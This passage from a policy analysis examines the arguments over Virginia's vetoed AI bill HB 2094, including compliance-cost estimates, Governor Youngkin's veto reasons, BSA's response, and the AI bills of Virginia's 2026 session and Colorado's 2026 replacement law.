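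An official estimate that California commissioned for similar rules on risk assessments and automated decisions offers a rough check. Rinehart (2025) explains in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that California's economists multiplied the hours each business would need by the wages of the staff who would do the work. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that many small firms would have to hire contractors, at hourly rates of $148 for the assessments and $395 for the software. The table applies both the staff wages and the contractor rates to the official hours.

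| California requirement | Hours per business, first year | Cost at official wages | Cost at contractor rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 120 | $6,768 | $17,760 |
| Automated decision rules | 240 to 360 | $21,874 to $32,810 | $94,800 to $142,200 |
| Total | 360 to 480 | $28,642 to $39,578 | $112,560 to $159,960 |

The economists expected later years to cost 15 to 30% as much, or roughly $4,300 to $11,900 a year at official wages. The bottom of the Virginia Institute's range is therefore plausible for a small firm. The top of the range is three times the highest contractor figure, which covers only the first year. For large corporations, $10 million would pay for about 50 full-time lawyers at the wage California assumed.

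California's estimates are also uncertain. The economists based the hours for risk assessments on conversations with industry, but used their own judgement for automated decisions. Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the hours, and two gave much higher figures than the state did. This is weak evidence because the chatbots had no compliance records to draw on. California's rules also differ from Virginia's bill. For example, California lets people opt out of automated decisions, while HB 2094 offered some people an appeal.

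Even so, at California's official first-year cost per business, Virginia would have needed about 7,300 to 10,100 affected businesses to reach $290 million, or about 1,800 to 2,600 if they all hired contractors. This is possible if many ordinary employers used high-risk AI, but hard to believe if the total covers only companies that build it.

The only estimate with a clear origin was of the state's own spending. Three extra staff for the Attorney General would cost $425,475 a year, according to a fiscal statement from the Virginia Legislative Information System. Thierer expected the number of staff to grow. He also complained that no state agency had studied the cost to business. The unexplained figures on his own side suggest that such a study would have been useful.

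### The patchwork of state laws

The U.S. Chamber and R Street warned that HB 2094 would add to a patchwork of conflicting state laws. State legislatures were considering about 921 AI bills by March 2025, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState cited in CIO Dive, though few were general bills like HB 2094.

The bill's drafters had anticipated the problem. In Transparency Coalition's *Victory in Virginia* (2025), Jai Jaisimha, who testified for the bill, points to a clause that let companies reuse an assessment completed for an equivalent law elsewhere. The clause would have saved some paperwork, but a vendor selling in both Colorado and Virginia would still have had to work out which products each state's law covered, and the two laws' definitions differed a good deal.

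The patchwork argument is sound within limits, but it counts against every state AI law, good or bad, and it equally supports having states copy one another's laws. In a later U.S. Chamber article on the "economic toll" of the patchwork, Crenshaw (2025) cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its law, and describes a Chamber analysis of comprehensive AI regulation nationwide. These are estimates of the cost of regulation, and they do not show how much of that cost comes from differences between state laws.

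### The European comparison

R Street told Youngkin that HB 2094 "essentially builds on the failed regulatory model" of the European Union, and NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made the same complaint in its own veto request. Caroli tested the claim clause by clause and rejected it. The bill did borrow concepts from Europe. Opponents missed one of them, a decision with a "legal or similarly significant" effect, which comes from the EU's data protection law rather than its AI Act. But several of the borrowed provisions made compliance easier, and the bill was much shorter than the AI Act, at about 6,000 words to 90,000. By Caroli's count, the AI Act places nine requirements on each high-risk system and ten more on the company that provides it, while HB 2094 gave developers two obligations. European authorities can also inspect a company unannounced and take a system off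 the market.

Thierer supports his claim that the European model fails by pointing out that the United States has 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies and Europe has two. That gap opened long before the AI Act became law in 2024, and differences in investment and market size could explain much of it. The figures are also weak evidence of how HB 2094, a much lighter law, would have affected Virginia.

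### The diversity exception

Stefan Padfield of the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, objected that the bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted companies' efforts to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In his comment to the House, he described such efforts as discrimination in the name of anti-discrimination and cited the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based admissions at Harvard.

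The exception would have changed only what counted as a violation of HB 2094. Civil rights law would have stayed the same, so an employer that chose staff by race would have faced the same lawsuits as before. The exception also concerned who gets into the applicant pool, not who gets the job. Advertising a post at more colleges expands the pool without rejecting anyone, whereas the Harvard case was about choosing among people who had already applied. Padfield's worry is more convincing if a company widened its pool by showing an advertisement only to people of certain races. The Attorney General might then have had to rely on laws other than HB 2094.

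### The consumer advocates' objections

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to senators on 16 February to oppose the bill unless it was amended. They asked for eight changes, including an outright ban on discriminatory AI tools, narrower exemptions, and a right for people to sue (EPIC, 2025). Consumer Reports also opposed the bill unless amended. It wanted developers to test their products for disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group even if unintended, and to be barred from selling products that cause it without justification.

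Their main concern was that companies could exclude themselves. EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) singled out the test of whether a system was "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions. A vendor or an employer could decide for itself that the bill did not cover its software, and because neither had to report to the Attorney General, nobody might ever check. EPIC said this had already happened under New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools and also lets companies judge whether it covers them. EPIC gave no figures for New York, but the text of Virginia's bill clearly allows companies to exclude themselves in this way.

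EPIC overstated some of its other points. It said that the bill did not prohibit algorithmic discrimination and so treated it as less harmful than other kinds of discrimination. The bill did lack such a ban, but other laws already prohibited algorithmic discrimination. Likewise, the bill gave individuals no new right to sue, but it left their existing rights in place. Good paperwork would have earned a company only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

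It is harder to say whether these flaws justified opposing the bill, since even a weak law would have given some Virginians notices and appeals that they otherwise lacked. Yet in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), EPIC said it was "pleased" by the veto. The history of privacy law helps explain why. According to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025), nineteen states had passed privacy laws, most of them based on an industry-approved framework that Virginia was the first to adopt, in 2021. Advocates who disliked that result had reason to fear that a weak AI law would spread in the same way.

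### Supporters, and BSA's place among the business groups

The Transparency Coalition was the bill's most visible outside supporter. Cappio praised the bill's protections against discrimination and said that naming specific standards made companies' obligations clear. Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia also backed the amended version, but Andrews does not report why.

Businesses therefore disagreed about the bill, and BSA fell between the groups that wanted a veto and the companies that endorsed the bill. Like the opponents, BSA worried about inconsistent state laws, but it wanted states to pass matching ones. The U.S. Chamber instead wanted lawmakers to rely on existing law and add rules only where they found gaps.

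Differences in membership probably explain part of this. HB 2094 would have put most of the compliance work on companies that use AI. The U.S. Chamber and ETA represent many of those companies, while BSA's members mainly sell software to them. But Chamber of Progress and NetChoice also represent technology companies, and both wanted a veto.

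## Why did Youngkin veto the bill, and how did BSA respond?

Youngkin said HB 2094 would burden businesses, especially small ones, and hold back the growth of AI in Virginia. BSA thanked him for considering the bill carefully and did not criticise his decision. Lawmakers had passed the bill by only a few votes, so they had no realistic chance of overriding him.

### The votes

The dates and counts in the table come from *HB2094* (2025), a bill history by the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP), which tracks state politics.

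| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | House passes its version | 51 to 47 |
| 19 February | Senate passes its substitute | 21 to 19 |
| 20 February | House accepts the Senate's text | 52 to 46 |
| 24 March | Youngkin vetoes the bill | None |
| 2 April | House sustains the veto | No tally listed |

Article V of the *Constitution of Virginia* (Virginia LIS) requires a veto override to win two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, including a majority of all members elected to it. If the same 98 delegates had voted again, supporters would have needed 66 votes, 14 more than they had on 20 February, and in the Senate they would have needed 27 of 40, six more than they had. Absences were unlikely to close the gap in the House, because even with all 52 supporters present, at least 20 of the 46 opponents would have had to stay away. The House voted first because the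 bill began there, and its decision ended the matter without a Senate vote.

Youngkin could also have returned the bill with amendments, as Andrews points out in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*. A simple majority in each chamber could then have accepted his changes. If either chamber had refused, the bill would normally have come back to him, and he could have vetoed it with no chance of an override. Proposing an exemption for small firms would therefore have carried little risk. His outright veto suggests that he objected to the bill's general approach and not only to its effect on small firms.

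### Youngkin's reasons

Youngkin explained his decision in a one-page message, *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025). He wrote that many laws already protect consumers, including laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. Opponents of the bill had made a similar argument about discrimination law. Youngkin's list was longer but less specific, since he named no statute. Libel also has little to do with decisions about jobs or loans. He did not address how hard it is for people to detect discrimination by software.

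He also objected that the bill's "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry. This is partly right, because only the legislature could have changed the statute's lists of covered decisions and excluded technologies. But the central duty was to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. The bill also recognised the latest version of the NIST risk framework, so companies could have followed new versions without waiting for lawmakers. BSA similarly told Colorado lawmakers in a 2026 letter that duties of care "are not static rules" and that their flexibility suits technologies like AI.

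Youngkin had a stronger argument when he wrote that the bill would most burden "smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments". The bill did not exempt them, but this was also the problem he could most easily have fixed with an amendment.

Youngkin predicted that the bill would harm job creation, business investment and the availability of new technology. To show what Virginia stood to lose, he cited his administration's record of adding thousands of technology jobs, securing hundreds of millions of dollars in growth and, in August 2024, meeting its goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups. These figures do not show how HB 2094 would have affected the economy, and he did not say how many of the startups built or used AI. He did not estimate job losses or compliance costs, although some summaries credit him with a compliance cost figure. His point about availability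 is plausible, because some vendors might have stopped selling hiring or lending software in Virginia to avoid the new duties.

### Executive Order 30

Youngkin presented his Executive Order 30, signed on 18 January 2024, as proof that he supported responsible governance of AI. The order set standards for how state agencies approve and use AI, issued guidelines for schools and called for standards for police, according to the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Youngkin also planned to spend $600,000 on pilot projects to test the agency standards.

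The order also created a task force. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Overview of the AI Task Force* lists 11 initial members, including academics, business founders and think tank staff. They were to meet twice a year, and their duties included advising on AI legislation. Youngkin did not say in his veto message whether they had advised him on HB 2094.

The order did little to replace the bill. It mainly governs the state's own use of AI, whereas HB 2094 excluded governments and regulated private companies. Ogletree Deakins notes that companies contracting with state agencies must also meet the order's standards. But the order would not have helped a job applicant whom a private employer rejected with résumé-screening software.

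### How the message compares with opponents' letters and federal policy

Youngkin's veto message is closest to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *House Bill 2094* (2025), a letter of 19 February asking for a veto. Both stress existing law and the burden on smaller businesses. Youngkin did not mention conflicting state laws, the European Union or vague definitions, which opponents had also raised with him, or the consumer advocates' complaint that the bill was too weak. The overlap with the Chamber's letter doesn't prove that it persuaded him, since these are common objections to business regulation and Youngkin had made economic growth a central part of his record.

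He also vetoed the bill as the federal government was turning against AI regulation. In his first week in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump issued an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House said the Biden administration's earlier order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. Vice President JD Vance then told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off". The law firm Davis Polk saw similarities between these arguments and those of Youngkin, whose phrase "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off" is very close to Vance's.

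Youngkin may have borrowed the phrase, but he did not mention federal policy in his veto message. When California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, he too argued that rules must keep pace with the technology. Youngkin's decision was consistent with federal policy, but there is no direct evidence that federal policy caused it.

### What BSA said about the veto

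In a BSA statement on 25 March, the day after the veto, Heather Curry said BSA appreciated the "careful consideration" Youngkin had given the bill. This is praise for how he made the decision, and it leaves open whether BSA agreed with the veto. She also praised lawmakers for listening to stakeholders.

Curry said the veto reflected a growing sense among leaders "from both parties" that governments should be cautious about regulating AI. She gave no examples, though Newsom's veto would support her claim. She also said HB 2094 had "focused on the right set of issues" by identifying safeguards for high-risk systems. She added that other leaders could learn from Virginia's work, and that BSA would keep working on rules that create "clarity and consistency".

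She did not say that Youngkin was wrong, express regret or ask lawmakers to override him, although their vote was eight days away.

A disappointed supporter of the bill would probably have said more than BSA did. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which had supported the bill, told Andrews he hoped that lawmakers would return to the issue "with renewed energy". Curry said nothing as direct about passing a similar bill in Virginia. BSA may still have wanted the bill to pass and been polite about losing. It praised the bill's subject, and its not calling for an override is only weak evidence against this reading, because an override was out of reach.

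Another reading is that BSA was relieved. Curry made the veto sound reasonable by describing it as part of a bipartisan trend towards caution. Two days later BSA reposted the opening of Inside AI Policy's *BSA Says Virginia Veto on AI Bill Reflects Growing Caution* (2025), which put that part of her statement in the headline. The article linked the caution to worries about the economic effects of regulation, which Curry had not mentioned. This is thin evidence of relief, since trade groups often repost press coverage of themselves. BSA is also willing to oppose bills openly, as it showed in Colorado a year later, but it is not known to have publicly opposed HB 2094.

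The most likely explanation is that BSA liked the bill's general approach but did not value this version enough to defend it against a governor it still had to work with. Curry's statement allowed BSA to stay on good terms with both Youngkin and the lawmakers he had overruled. It is unclear from the statement whether BSA would have preferred the final text to no law.

### Virginia's 2026 session

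In November 2025, Democrats won full control of Virginia's government, and Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin as governor. Maldonado soon announced she would try again. Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare and Beyond* (2025) describes her plan for a narrower version of HB 2094 that would apply only to healthcare and include some form of impact assessment. She was cautious about letting individuals sue, and recalled that Democrats had lost control of the state after an earlier period of rapid lawmaking. She also said too few people had the skills to audit AI systems.

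Maldonado does not appear to have filed the bill she described. The closest was her bill on AI in mental health care, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 668* (2026). It would have let therapists use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but would not have let AI make treatment decisions by itself or counsel clients. It did not require impact assessments or impose duties on developers. A House subcommittee voted 6 to 4 on 4 February to set it aside, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026), and it died in committee two weeks later. The Senate passed a companion bill 39 to 0, but on 2 March a House committee postponed it to the next session, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026).

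Another delegate's bill was closer to HB 2094. According to the summary in Legilist's *HB 999* (2026), it would have added rules for automated decisions to Virginia's existing laws on civil rights, lending and housing. Companies would have had to tell people when they used an automated decision system and test the system for bias every year. The bill built on the laws that opponents of HB 2094 had wanted to rely on, but it died in the House Appropriations Committee.

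An executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 made lawmakers wary of AI bills in general. It threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia could lose more than $800 million, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, therefore set three conditions for AI bills: they could not endanger the broadband money, conflict with the state's privacy law or carry significant costs that the state budget did not cover.

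Maldonado blamed the order's "chilling effect" for the failure of her bill on chatbots. Senator Saddam Salim thought his cautious colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen". His own bill, which would have stopped health insurers from relying only on AI to deny claims, passed the Senate 23 to 16 before Hayes's committee postponed it. Hayes said in VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) that many of the bills were also premature and technically unsound.

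Lawmakers agreed unanimously on a more modest measure about outside checks on AI. Cardinal News' *From artificial intelligence to zoos* (2026) describes it as a plan to license independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. The official text from Virginia LIS instead requires a legislative commission to study whether such a plan is feasible and report by 1 November 2026. The study addresses the shortage of auditors that Maldonado had described, but it puts no duties on companies that use AI to make decisions about people.

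### Colorado replaces its law

In August 2025, Colorado's legislature moved to delay the state's 2024 AI law after failing to agree on changes. BSA welcomed the delay. Its policy director, Meghan Pensyl, said in *BSA Praises Colorado Senate's Passage of Implementation Delay for AI Law* (Jenkins, 2025) that the state could now write "clearer, more practical rules".

Governor Jared Polis set up a working group, which spent six months on a replacement. Sponsors introduced it as SB26-189 on 1 May 2026, 12 days before the session ended, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026). The bill replaced the category of high-risk AI systems with "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, and put more weight on disclosure and consumer rights.

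BSA objected within days. In BSA's *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (4 May 2026), Craig Albright said the bill would take Colorado's law "in the wrong direction". He complained that it would cover too much, disrupt existing contracts between developers and deployers, and make developers liable for decisions outside their control.

The following day Pensyl sent a Senate committee a longer letter. BSA welcomed some changes, including the removal of the duty to report to the Attorney General, a requirement it had opposed since 2024. But it wanted lawmakers to revise six definitions, and it objected strongly to making developers liable under the state's anti-discrimination law. It preferred that the law give each company clear duties suited to its role and penalise companies that failed to meet them. It also spoke well of a duty of care, especially one "paired with a specific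 list of actions" for satisfying it.

HB 2094 would have worked in roughly this way. The letter shows that BSA still favoured a similar structure a year later, at least when the alternative was wider liability for developers. It does not mention Virginia, so it does not prove that BSA had supported the vetoed bill.

BSA's argument against that liability, like its earlier argument against reporting, was weaker where the vendor had sold a biased model. BSA itself cited a company's obligation to make products safe for ordinary use as one example of a duty of care, and manufacturers can be liable for defects even though they do not control what their customers do.

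Other technology companies were more willing to accept the bill. The Colorado Technology Association testified in favour on 5 May, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The state's chamber of commerce and Consumer Reports asked for amendments. The committee adopted two amendments and approved the bill 5 to 0. BSA repeated its objections almost word for word to the next committee on 6 May, which suggests the amendments had not satisfied it.

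Polis signed the bill on 14 May. BSA did not get its main request, because the final law still allowed developers to be held liable. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the law also voided contract clauses that would compensate a company for its own discriminatory use of the technology. A vendor therefore could not use a contract to make an employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination.

BSA then commented on the rules that would put Colorado's AI law into practice, sending its *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) to the state's Attorney General on 13 July. The state filed draft rules on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower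 Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).
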